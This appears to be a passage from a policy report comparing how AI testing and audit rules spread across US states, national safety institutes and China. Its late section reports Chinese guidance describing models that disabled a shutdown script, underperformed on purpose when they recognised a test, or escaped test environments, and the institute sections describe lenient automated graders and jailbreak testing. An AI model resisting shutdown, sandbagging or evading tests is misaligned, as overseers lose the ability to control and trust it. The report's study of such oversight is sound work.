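CSIS's comparison gets a few of these points wrong. It attributes the 15-day deadline to Illinois and dates the start of SB 53 to January 2027. It also warns that evaluators in Illinois could face penalties for breaches, which might deter small research groups, but the enacted text penalises only developers. The concern would have made more sense for SB 1047, which included penalties for auditors.

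### Shared advisers or copied text

CSIS argues that American and European rules for frontier models resemble one another because they evolved together, not because the EU exported its approach. President Biden's executive order came before the EU had settled its chapter on such models, and the same small group of companies, academics and campaigners then worked on both sides of the Atlantic. Bengio publicly supported SB 1047 and began chairing the EU working group shortly after the veto. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was a vice-chair of another working group on the code and co-wrote the report that Newsom commissioned. Some of the campaign groups shared funders.

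These careers point to different kinds of influence. If Bengio took lessons from SB 1047 to Brussels, that was diffusion from California to the EU, whereas Bommasani advised both governments over roughly the same period. CSIS's account is consistent with both kinds, but its evidence is mostly about who took part, and it does not trace particular clauses to particular people.

Within the United States there is much better evidence of direct copying. The Illinois act shares two phrases with SB 1047, which required developers to "annually retain" an auditor and required the auditor to assess the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel". Two drafters are very unlikely to have come up with the second phrase independently. Illinois legislators may have taken the wording from SB 1047 or from the early New York bill, but it almost certainly started in California.

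In the California bill that Newsom vetoed, the audit covered compliance with "this section," which included a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Illinois has nearly the same audit clause but no such ban, so its audit is much narrower.

The rest of the Illinois act borrows from the laws that passed. It has the same definition of catastrophic risk as SB 53, and the same sentence saying that a fall in share value is not property damage. Its 72-hour deadline and the size of its fines match New York's. An earlier bill with the same title, Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026), would also have created a public computing service called ILCompute. California's SB 53 had provided for one called CalCompute.

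Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) calls the act "modeled after similar laws in California and New York", and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a core template that all three states now use. Illinois added an audit requirement to that template, but the idea was not new to the state's legislature. Illinois General Assembly's *HB4705*, a bill by Representative Daniel Didech that combined frontier safety with child protection, also included one.

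Another bill in the Illinois General Assembly would have treated developers as complying with some of its duties if they agreed to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which covers codes of practice. Its drafters evidently knew and trusted the European system. The enacted law has a similar clause but accepts only federal rules as a substitute.

Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, interprets the pattern differently from CSIS, seeing the three state laws as apparently coordinated and as moving the United States towards something comparable to the EU's AI Act. The coordination is plausible, and CSIS also reports that state legislators worked together. But the laws' similarity to the AI Act is weak evidence of European influence when the closest textual matches are with California's law.

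On balance, CSIS is right that there was little export from the EU, but "evolved together" is too vague a description of what happened among the states. They copied one another's texts, and their motive looks like emulation. No frontier developer had been through an audit under any of these laws, so Illinois had no results to learn from. Its legislators could have learned which clauses survived politically, but they kept the one that California and New York had dropped. It is less clear why that clause survived in Illinois. CSIS notes that official concern about frontier models rose after April 2026, when Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because it could find software vulnerabilities. That concern may have helped, though Didech's bill shows that the idea already had support in the legislature.

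### Federal pressure on the states

The federal government has tried to stop this copying. A large budget bill included a moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it. On 11 December, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and raised the possibility of withholding some federal funds from states whose laws the administration considered onerous.

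This is coercion, but it works against diffusion, like the state laws in the smoking study that barred cities from passing their own. The executive order is weaker than those laws because a president cannot cancel a state law by order, so the administration has to win in court or find money it can lawfully withhold.

Dunne credits the order with getting Colorado, Utah and Texas to narrow or roll back legislation. That is doubtful for Texas's main AI act, which the governor had signed six months before the order. The order did not stop the laws on frontier developers. Hochul signed RAISE just over a week after it, and Pritzker signed the Illinois act the following July. New York and Illinois are rich states whose Democratic governors may have gained politically from defying Trump, so poorer states might react differently.

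The other federal approach is to adopt an audit requirement while overriding state laws. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years and required twice-yearly audits of the largest developers, as Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported.

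The federal draft would have required auditors to hold a licence from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that also has voluntary testing agreements with developers. This would have settled who counts as an auditor, a question that New York City and Illinois both left open. CSIS traces the idea of such licensed organisations to laws that Virginia and Connecticut had recently enacted, so the draft borrowed from the states it would have restrained.

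Dunne argues that the American draft was stricter than the EU's AI Act because manufacturers in Europe can declare their own compliance. They can for most high-risk systems, but the Code of Practice is a fairer comparison for frontier models, and it calls for outside evaluators. The draft would still have been stricter than the Code because it would have made outside evaluators compulsory.

Obernolte presented the draft as a clear national framework that would protect Americans and promote innovation, while Trahan, its other sponsor, stressed AI's threats to security and safety (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework*, 2026). Supporters of a single federal law also point to the cost of a patchwork of state laws, and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn developers in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that Illinois has added to that patchwork. This argument is weaker than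 it sounds for frontier developers, because the three state laws share most of their definitions and a company that prepared for the Illinois audit would already have done most of what California and New York require.

Unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats opposed the draft, mainly because it would have frozen state protections. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Opponents have another reason for caution, because the audit requirement was dropped during negotiations in both Sacramento and Albany. If Congress also dropped it but kept the preemption of state laws, the country would lose its only enacted audit requirement for frontier developers without a federal replacement.

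Illinois tried to prepare for a federal law by letting developers follow designated federal rules instead of its act, but only if those rules also require independent audits that are at least as strict or substantially equivalent. This would keep the audit requirement in place if a weaker federal rule left state law alone, but not if a valid act of Congress overrode state law.

On 23 July the sponsors introduced part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The bill would set uniform national standards for audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that by mid-September none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the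 House floor.

In October a draft bill leaked in which Anthropic proposed its own rules for the outside audits it would face. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, called it a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others, and doubted that it was better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law.

Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December 2026. If the FRONTIER Act does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. The Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

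## Government testing institutes and their joint exercises

Under the laws on frontier developers, a company tests its own model or hires somebody to check its work. Britain instead created a public body to test models, the AI Safety Institute, which it announced in November 2023, around the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park. Other governments soon set up their own institutes. Most of them cannot demand access to a model or stop its release. But several have run the same tests on the same model and published where their scores differed, which shows in unusual detail what can happen to a test when a second government runs it.

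### How the institutes spread

The British institute grew out of a taskforce the government had started earlier in 2023 with £100 million. Its job was to test advanced models, do safety research and share what it learned. The United States announced its institute the same week as Britain and put it inside NIST, where Congress allowed it up to $10 million. Japan followed in February 2024, Singapore in May, and South Korea and Canada in November. Japan and South Korea used existing public technology agencies, while Singapore gave the role to a university centre. Canada promised C$50 million over five years. These sums cover different periods and duties, so they are only a rough guide to capacity.

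Emulation is the most likely explanation for most of these institutes. Japan opened its institute about three months before the British institute published its first test results, so Japan had no results to learn from. The American and British governments announced their institutes too close together for the timing to show that either copied the other.

Some institutes had more access to models than others. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US institute test their models before release, and the American and British institutes then jointly tested new models from both companies. That November, the institutes formed an international network. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

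Britain's institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and dropped bias and freedom of speech from its work. In June, the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department told it to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to guard American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. In December, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), with the UK as coordinator, according to DSIT's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

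CSIS sees the renaming of the national institutes as part of a wider move away from the language of safety, but both institutes kept testing, and CAISI later gained access to more companies' models. The United States missed the network's July 2025 exercise, a month after its institute was renamed, but the network's 2026 guidance builds on a NIST document.

### Shared software and borrowed tasks

Institutes can share much of an evaluation method as software. Britain's institute gives away a program called Inspect, which sends questions to a model, runs any tools the model calls, scores the answers and keeps a log. Another institute can rerun the test from the same files instead of rebuilding it from a written description. Singapore's Moonshot, from the same family of tools as AI Verify, does similar work.

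The institutes also use each other's test tasks. For the second joint exercise, Japan supplied a set of questions about private and sensitive information, which its team had translated into ten languages. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the third. The hacking tests in that exercise used CAISI's version of the Cybench benchmark, although the United States did not take part.

Institutes also share knowledge through direct contact between their staff. An April 2024 agreement between Britain and the United States proposed exploring staff exchanges, and technical experts from three institutes met weekly during the first joint exercise. Singapore also sent the other institutes a marking guide and a tool for calculating results, so that markers in different countries would apply the same definitions.

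### Three joint exercises

The network has published three exercises. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described the first as a proof of concept. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, reported on the second, which the network had presented in Paris in February 2025. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, covered the third, on *agents*, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. It had two strands:

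| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025: leaks and fraud | July 2025: hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the models | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore; Japan and Australia repeated one language each | Singapore; France and South Korea ran variations | UK, EU, Australia |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | One closed, one open | Two open |
| Languages | 14 in one of three tests | 10 | 9 | No comparison |
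| Tasks | School maths, reading, general knowledge | Up to 699 prompts on crime, privacy, copyright and jailbreaking | 156 per language | 119 puzzles |
| Grader | Known answers | A language model, then people | Two language models, and people | A hidden code the agent must find |
| Results | Maths: 94.8% to 96.4% correct | Acceptable answers: 85.1% and 73.7% on average | Passes: about 46% and 23% on average | Easier set: 67.5% and 56.5%; harder set: 10.5% and 8.2% |

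The reports on the second and third exercises do not show which model got which score, because the institutes were studying the tests more than the models.

In the tests for leaks and fraud, where pass rates were low, an agent failed if it did something harmful, if it refused a harmless task or, in some tasks, if it could not work the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks. An agent with a pass rate of 46 per cent therefore did not necessarily behave dangerously in the other 54 per cent, and a more competent agent could score higher without being more cautious.

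### From a question to a score

A score depends on a chain of choices, and the exercises found problems at nearly every link.

The first is *translation*. In the second exercise, an English prompt asked a model to "forge" handwriting. The Malay version used a word for "copy", so the model was answering a milder request. A correctly translated prompt can still fail as a test if the law differs between countries. One prompt tested whether models would help infringe the copyright in T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the Canadian team pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016.

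The next factor is the *prompt*, the instructions around the question. In the first exercise, three institutes gave Llama the same reading test, which includes questions that the text does not answer. They scored the answers using F1, which combines how much of the model's answer is right with how much of the right answer it includes. Britain gave basic instructions and got 73.3. Singapore added four worked examples and got 77.5. The Americans told the model to reason step by step, spent more time refining detailed instructions, and got 82.7. All three scores are legitimate, but the British one is closer to the model's unaided performance and the American one to what it can do with help.

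A small error in the prompt can matter as much. The prompt for one hacking puzzle called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", and four of ten attempts failed because of it.

*Sampling settings* determine how the model chooses each word. A higher "temperature" makes it pick less likely words more often. On the easier hacking puzzles, raising the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 cut one model's average score by about 39 per cent. The other model's score hardly changed, probably because its other settings already limited it to likely words. South Korea's team found no significant effect of temperature in the leaks and fraud tasks, so a setting that matters in one test may not matter in another. Results also vary by chance. For 45 of the 79 easier puzzles, one model succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others, so a single attempt at any of these could have given either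 result.

The software must then read the model's answer. Singapore first measured Llama's accuracy on the school maths test at 89.9 per cent, well below the other two institutes' scores. The three teams shared code and logs, and traced the differences to how their programs extracted the final answer and how much text they let the model write. If a model needs 300 words to reach "42" and the program stops it after 250, it marks the answer wrong even though the model could have solved the question. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2 per cent, with no change to the model.

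The last step is the *grader*. When no single answer is correct, testers often have another language model do the marking. The Japanese team compared this automated grader with people on 400 answers from each of the two models in the second exercise:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable, according to the automated grader | 359 (89.75%) | 389 (97.25%) |
| Acceptable, according to people | 319 (79.75%) | 370 (92.5%) |
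| Unacceptable answers that the grader accepted | 40 of 81 | 19 of 30 |

If a regulator required a score of 85 per cent, Model 1 would pass with the automated grader and fail with human markers on the same answers. The grader also narrowed the gap between the two models from 12.75 percentage points to 7.5, because it wrongly accepted 40 of Model 1's answers but only 19 of Model 2's.

Disagreement across the exercise usually arose when an answer opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway, because the grader judged the answer by its warning. In a French test, a model with the secret password "Delta012" replied that it could not reveal the password but could confirm that it was not "Delta012". The grader recorded the secret as kept.

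Human marking also has flaws. South Korea's four reviewers often disagreed, and some changed their minds on a second reading. The Japanese team noted that markers in the second exercise could see the automated grader's verdict, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. If so, the true gap is wider than the table shows. For the third exercise, Singapore kept these verdicts off the main marking sheet.

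Automated grading was less reliable for agents, where the grader has to judge a whole series of actions. One automated grader disagreed with people on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

### What the institutes learned

In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and released its first guidance for outside evaluators, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance addresses many of the problems above. It recommends running each question several times, recording every setting, keeping full logs, and checking automated graders against human graders on a representative sample. It also recommends refining prompts on one set of questions and reporting results from another, because otherwise evaluators may measure how well the prompt fits the test. As a starting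 point, it suggests using 70 to 80 per cent of the questions for refining prompts and the rest for the final score.

The institutes changed their methods after seeing one another's results, which is better evidence of learning than most other cases offer. They learned how to measure a model, but not whether government testing prevents harm. The guidance also excludes tests of agents and attempts to break a model's safeguards. It doesn't cover how to interpret results either, so it gives a government little help deciding what score is good enough. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network will pay particular attention to agents next.

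Some members had much less chance to practise than others. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each of the ten members did in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs in any of the exercises.

Kenya's role in the exercises grew. In the second, its staff marked and analysed answers in Kiswahili, and in the third they also designed tasks about phishing and impersonation. But Singapore ran those tasks, and Kenya's markers used Singapore's scoring framework. Adan and colleagues found that Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but found no public record that it has its own computing power.

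They call this a "control gap" and recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead part of the work. Canada was in a similar position, so national income does not fully explain the division, and the documents do not show whether either country wanted to run models. Dividing the work avoids paying ten institutes to run identical tests, but Kenya may be unable to check a new model for Kiswahili fraud unless another institute agrees to run the test. Adan and colleagues found no joint exercise published after July 2025, so the public record shows no later opportunity for Kenya to have such a test run in one.

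Here is how far Kenya's part in the third exercise differed from what the British and American institutes do:

| Part | British institute | CAISI | Kenya in the July 2025 exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The developer's agreement | The developer's agreement | The network's choice |
| Object | Advanced models, some before release | Advanced models, some before release | Two agents, in Kiswahili |
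| Method | The institute's own tests | The institute's own tests | Common tasks, ten of them Kenyan |
| Pass mark | None for a model | None for a model | Pass or fail on each task; none for a model |
| Assessor | The institute | The institute | Kenyan markers, using Singapore's test runs |
| Disclosure | Some results | Some results | A joint report without model names |
| Consequence | None in law | None in law | None |

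### Voluntary access in 2026

Critics of the institutes object to what the bottom row of the table shows. A developer can decline a test, or release a model that did badly in one. The critics argue that a government relying on companies' goodwill will get the least access when a company expects bad results.

Recent American policy gives the critics some support. After Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April 2026, the White House briefly considered requiring a government review before the most capable models could be released. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, talked about releasing models once they had "been proven safe". The order that followed in June created only a voluntary framework, through which companies can give the government access before release. CSIS reports that CAISI also made testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to those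 it had with OpenAI and Anthropic. These companies may have valued the testing, but they also had a reason to cooperate while the government was considering a mandatory review.

Defenders of voluntary testing reply that the methods must be sound before a result can have legal consequences, and that companies share more with testers who cannot punish them. The first exercise supports the point about methods. If the pass mark on the maths test had been 95 per cent, Llama would have passed in the United States and Singapore and failed in Britain, even after the three teams had compared their code. Before Singapore corrected its program, the model would have failed there too. A company shut out of a market because of such a difference would have had a fair complaint.

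The second half is weaker than it sounds. The institutes need a company's goodwill to test unreleased models or examine the internals of closed ones, but they learned most of these lessons, including that their graders were too lenient, from models that anyone could download.

Access also depends on the developer's home government. CSIS also reports that on 12 June 2026, the United States used export controls to block non-US citizens from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Read literally, the controls would have shut out most testers at the other nine members' institutes.

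The two views conflict less if governments separate the right to test models from the consequences of the results. A law could require developers to let an institute test their models and publish the results, but set no pass mark until different institutes reliably get the same score. Companies could then not refuse testing, even while the methods were still improving. But an institute might find something alarming and have no authority to act on it, though publication would at least make the finding hard to ignore.

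Britain now wants a broader agreement. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will promote during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. The compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (EconoTimes, 2026).

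The day before, the heads of the AI Security Institute had written to Burnham that nobody knows how to make a model reliably behave as its developers intend, and that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). The letter strengthens the case for independent checks, but it also gives reason not to treat a good test result as proof of safety.

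The compact is still a proposal, and its supporters will have to settle who counts as independent and whether developers must cooperate. They will also have to account for countries outside the testing network. China, India and Brazil belong to the G20 but not to the network, so they would have to accept scores from tests they didn't help design or get enough access to run their own.

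## China's pass marks for chatbots

The testing institutes publish scores without setting a pass mark, but China has had minimum scores for chatbots since 2024. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must first test it with questions on 31 kinds of risk, and the regulator then runs its own tests.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI contained little about how to test a model. The numerical test requirements came from *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), known as TC260-003. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, wrote it for companies registering a service. In April 2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the national standard GB/T 45654-2025. It keeps most of the earlier text and took effect that November.

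### How a chatbot passes or fails

The company writes its own test questions, at least 2,000 of them, and updates them every month. They must cover all 31 risks:

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subverting state power, harming the national image, pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, gender, health | 50 |
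| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright, trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Privacy, defamation, danger to health | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Badly wrong or useless medical or financial answers | 20 |

These minimums add up to 17 × 50 + 14 × 20 = 1,130 questions, so the company decides what the other 870 are about. The company also needs two smaller sets, one of questions the chatbot should refuse and one of questions it should answer. The second set covers subjects such as China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age and health. This set is meant to catch chatbots that avoid every sensitive subject.

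| Test | Questions available | Random sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers | At least 2,000 | At least 1,000 for human graders and 1,000 for software | At least 90% free of all 31 risks, in both samples |
| Questions to refuse | At least 500 | At least 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | At least 500 | At least 300 | At most 5% refused |

Suppose human graders accept 930 of a chatbot's 1,000 answers and the software accepts 950, both above the required 900. The chatbot also refuses 291 of the 300 questions it should refuse, more than the required 285. But it fails because it refuses 24 of the 300 questions it should answer, and the limit is 15. The company retrains it to refuse less often. It then refuses only 12 of the questions it should answer, but fails again because it refuses only 282 of those it should refuse. On the third attempt, it refuses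 14 of the questions it should answer and 287 of those it should refuse, so it passes.

The limit on refusals stops a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse almost everything, since a refusal rarely contains anything forbidden. The chatbot must also score 90 per cent with human graders, so it cannot pass solely because an automated grader is lenient, which was a problem in the institutes' joint exercises.

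The 90 per cent pass mark applies only to the total, which creates the same problem as Canada's questionnaire. If 20 of the 2,000 questions concern danger to someone's health, a sample of 1,000 will contain about ten of them, and the chatbot could answer all ten dangerously and still score 99 per cent. A chatbot can also pass the refusal test by chance. One that refuses 94 per cent of a large question set would reach 95 per cent in more than a quarter of random samples of 300, and neither document limits how often a company may draw a new sample.

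Companies also write questions of different difficulty, so two scores of 93 per cent may not mean the same thing. The test doesn't require anyone to try to trick the chatbot. The pseudonymous analyst Bit Wise pointed this out about the 2024 draft of the standard in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*. A chatbot could refuse a direct question about the Tiananmen Square protests, then answer it if the user claims to be studying foreign misinformation.

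The national standard kept all the pass marks but gave less weight to the two refusal rates by moving them to an appendix "for reference". The 90 per cent mark stayed in the main text. The standard improved on the earlier document by requiring questions in every language the service supports and every kind of output, including images and audio. It dropped a rule that three senior managers, or two if one held two of the roles, sign the report on an in-house assessment.

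### From the company's test to registration

A company may hire an outside assessor, but almost none had done so by 2024, according to Bit Wise's industry sources. When a company registers its service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, it submits its assessment, test questions and list of blocked keywords. It also gives officials accounts so that they can test the model before launch.

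Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* describes this second stage, based on interviews with Chinese lawyers in the spring of 2024. If officials are dissatisfied with the model, the company adjusts it and the officials test it again, sometimes over several rounds. No company formally fails, but some may be stuck in this process for a long time. The CAC does not publish its questions. Provincial offices often expect better results than the written minimums, and NetEase, which sells compliance services, recommends 5,000 to 10,000 questions and a refusal rate of at least 97 per cent.

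Scholars disagree about whether this is registration or licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang reports that lawyers think companies only have to file their assessments, while Matt Sheehan argues that officials treat registration as a licence by withholding acceptance until they are satisfied. Sheehan's view fits the interviews better, at least for public chatbots, because the regulator can keep a service offline.

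Many services pass the test. The CAC had registered 190 by August 2024 and 439 by the end of June 2025 (MLex, 2025), and it registered another 48 in the first two months of 2026 (Digital Policy Alert). The government does not publish unsuccessful applications, so these figures do not show how hard the test is. Telecom Live's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, describes agencies that prepare chatbots for the test. If they prepare a chatbot only for likely questions, a higher score may not mean that it is safer.

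### What another government could reuse

| Part | China's test | What a borrower could use |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Public services that could shape opinion or mobilise people | A trigger based on public access |
| Object | Training data, safeguards and the model's own answers, before any filter changes them | All of it |
| Method | Random samples of questions on 31 risks | The sampling rules, with a different list of risks |
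| Pass mark | 90% acceptable, 95% correct refusals, 5% wrong refusals | The three rates, though neither document explains the figures |
| Assessor | The company, then the regulator | The same, if the regulator has people who can test models |
| Disclosure | Test files to the regulator; a public list of registered services | Little, if the public is to see results |
| Consequence | No public launch until the regulator is satisfied | Only with legal power to block a launch |

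A government could replace the eight risks about socialist values with risks of its own choosing and keep the scoring rules. For a medical chatbot, the questions to refuse might include how to poison someone, and the questions to answer might include how much paracetamol is safe. Refusing to answer a parent's question about paracetamol would rightly count against the chatbot.

The political content has to be removed, because it decides much of the result. In a Fudan University test of difficult questions about socialist values, a Chinese chatbot scored 66.4 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 7.1 per cent, according to Eulerpool's *China Tightens AI Supervision with Stricter Censorship Regulations*, a repost of a 2024 Financial Times report. Fudan's test was unofficial, but it shows that a capable model can score very badly when the questions measure political agreement.

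### Little sign of spread

Bit Wise's two explainers for foreign readers mention no government outside China that has adopted the test, although foreign adoption was not their subject. The closest thing to an export is a claim in *China Issues First National Standard on Generative AI Service Security*, on the technology website BestHub, that the Chinese company Ant Group brought its testing experience to standards of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The claim does not cover the pass marks.

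The political content is the obvious reason other governments have not adopted China's test. Emulation depends on a respected source, and few elected ministers would want to defend a test that China uses to enforce socialist values. But this does not explain why nobody seems to have copied just the sampling rules or the limit on refusals. Governments can borrow one part of a policy, as New York City did when it used a federal formula without the law around it.

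The language barrier explains even less. SESEC, a European standards expert's office in China, described TC260-003 in English in *China Issued the Technical Document on Basic Security Requirements*, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated the document within about five weeks of its release. The Center's translation of the final standard is dated May 2026, almost 11 months after the Chinese text went online, but that gap could at most have delayed a government that wanted to borrow from the standard.

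China also has fewer established channels for spreading its test than the European standards bodies or the promoters of Canada's questionnaire. In 2024 it announced a project to help developing countries build AI capacity, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) proposes coordinating technical standards through the World AI Cooperation Organization. If the test does spread, these are plausible routes.

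Two further obstacles probably matter more than language. A pass mark is of little use to a government that cannot block a launch, and most of the governments in the earlier cases have no such power over chatbots. The CAC also publishes neither scores nor evidence that registered chatbots cause less harm, so outsiders have little to learn from. They may simply not be interested in the method, but seeing its results would give them more reason to be.

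The test can affect people abroad even if no other government copies it. The 90 per cent pass mark applies to the model's own answers, so a company may have to train the model to pass instead of relying on a filter. If the company releases that model for download, foreign users may get answers shaped for the Chinese regulator.

### Why a rule that stayed at home matters

Research on how rules spread can easily mislead if it covers only the rules that did. Suppose that five out of six widely copied AI rules had an English translation and exact numbers, and so did 20 out of 24 rules that nobody copied. The share is the same in both groups, so these features do not explain which rules spread.

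China's test was quickly translated into English, set exact numbers and had hundreds of registered services, so these features are evidently not enough for a test to spread to other governments. This single case can rule out simple explanations, but it can't show what was missing, because the test differs from the others in its politics, its channels and its reliance on a power to block launches.

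The smoking study avoided part of this problem by including cities that never passed a law. But Shipan and Volden chose a policy that had become popular. A fuller study would also include laws that only one city passed.

### Loss of control enters Chinese guidance

TC260-003 also told companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to consider whether models could help make malware or biological and chemical weapons. It set no test for any of these risks, and the national standard dropped the passage.

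These concerns reappeared in the same committee's AI Safety Governance Framework, voluntary guidance first published in September 2024 and revised each September since. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found that the second version went into more depth on weapons and on loss of control, in which humans can no longer direct or stop an AI system. It proposed "circuit breakers" for extreme situations.

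The third version describes models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, did worse on purpose when they recognised a test, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. TC260 attributes these cases to industry reports and does not name the laboratories.

Foreign influence on the framework is likely but hard to measure. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists Chinese experts, including Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Brian Tse of the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI, on the same steering committee as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, so ideas could pass in both directions. But a speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* attributed China's growing concern largely to the technology, and partly to groups within China raising the issue. To that extent, China and Western governments may have been responding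 separately to the same technology.

Chinese officials also adapted the idea to their own concerns. Sheehan and Singer think the fear of AI escaping human control includes a fear that it will escape the Communist Party's control. The third version lists foreign export controls as a safety risk because they could cut off supplies of chips and software.

### Red lines from Shanghai

The borrowing is clearer in the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in 2025. It uses capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs extra precautions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces the idea of company policies based on such thresholds to METR's own work in 2023. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the thresholds in the Seoul commitments as "redlines". The Shanghai framework has red lines for intolerable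 risks and adds yellow lines as early warnings.

The framework also considers where a model operates and who might misuse it, so the same ability can pose different risks in different settings. An assessment using the framework originally covered seven areas, including biological and chemical risks. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) covered five: hacking, manipulation, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication.

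The larger change is in who assesses the models. Western developers mostly assess their own. Concordia AI separately runs a monitoring platform that compares models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, according to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*. Outside assessment by a common standard is better than self-assessment, but Western developers at least promise to act when their models cross a threshold, and Concordia AI cannot make developers act. In August 2026 it reported that several models had crossed a key threshold (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*).

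Emulation through professional networks best explains this borrowing. When the Shanghai framework appeared, capability thresholds were less than two years old and there was little evidence that they had prevented harm, but they were already the usual format among researchers who knew one another.

Chinese regulators could turn some of this guidance into requirements. TC260 drafted a plan for technical standards four months after the first version of its framework, and Sheehan and Singer expect China to move from guidance to binding rules much faster than the United States. The law scholar Wen Yuheng says regulators can already judge companies against the third version (华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026)). A binding test for loss of control would need a different method from the chatbot test, because a model that detects that it is being tested could answer all 2,000 questions correctly and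 behave differently afterwards.

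## What twenty jurisdictions kept and left out

Of the eight cases, only China's sets minimum scores that an AI system must reach, and most leave the testing to whoever built or uses the system. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined a wider group of governments and found much the same pattern beyond these well-known rules. Many official documents call for tests, but few are binding and most do not explain what counts as passing.

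### How the study works

The study covers "AI middle powers", which Schwab and colleagues define as jurisdictions that have no frontier developer but still influence how people use AI. They use California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations to identify frontier developers. The sample therefore includes France and Canada, although Mistral AI and Cohere train general-purpose models there. The others are Australia, Brazil, Chile, the EU, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the United Kingdom.

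The study leaves out the United States and China, so it cannot test whether New York City's hiring audits, the Illinois audit or China's chatbot test are typical. About half of the twenty jurisdictions also appear in the earlier cases, so the study is a partial check on those cases and not an independent one.

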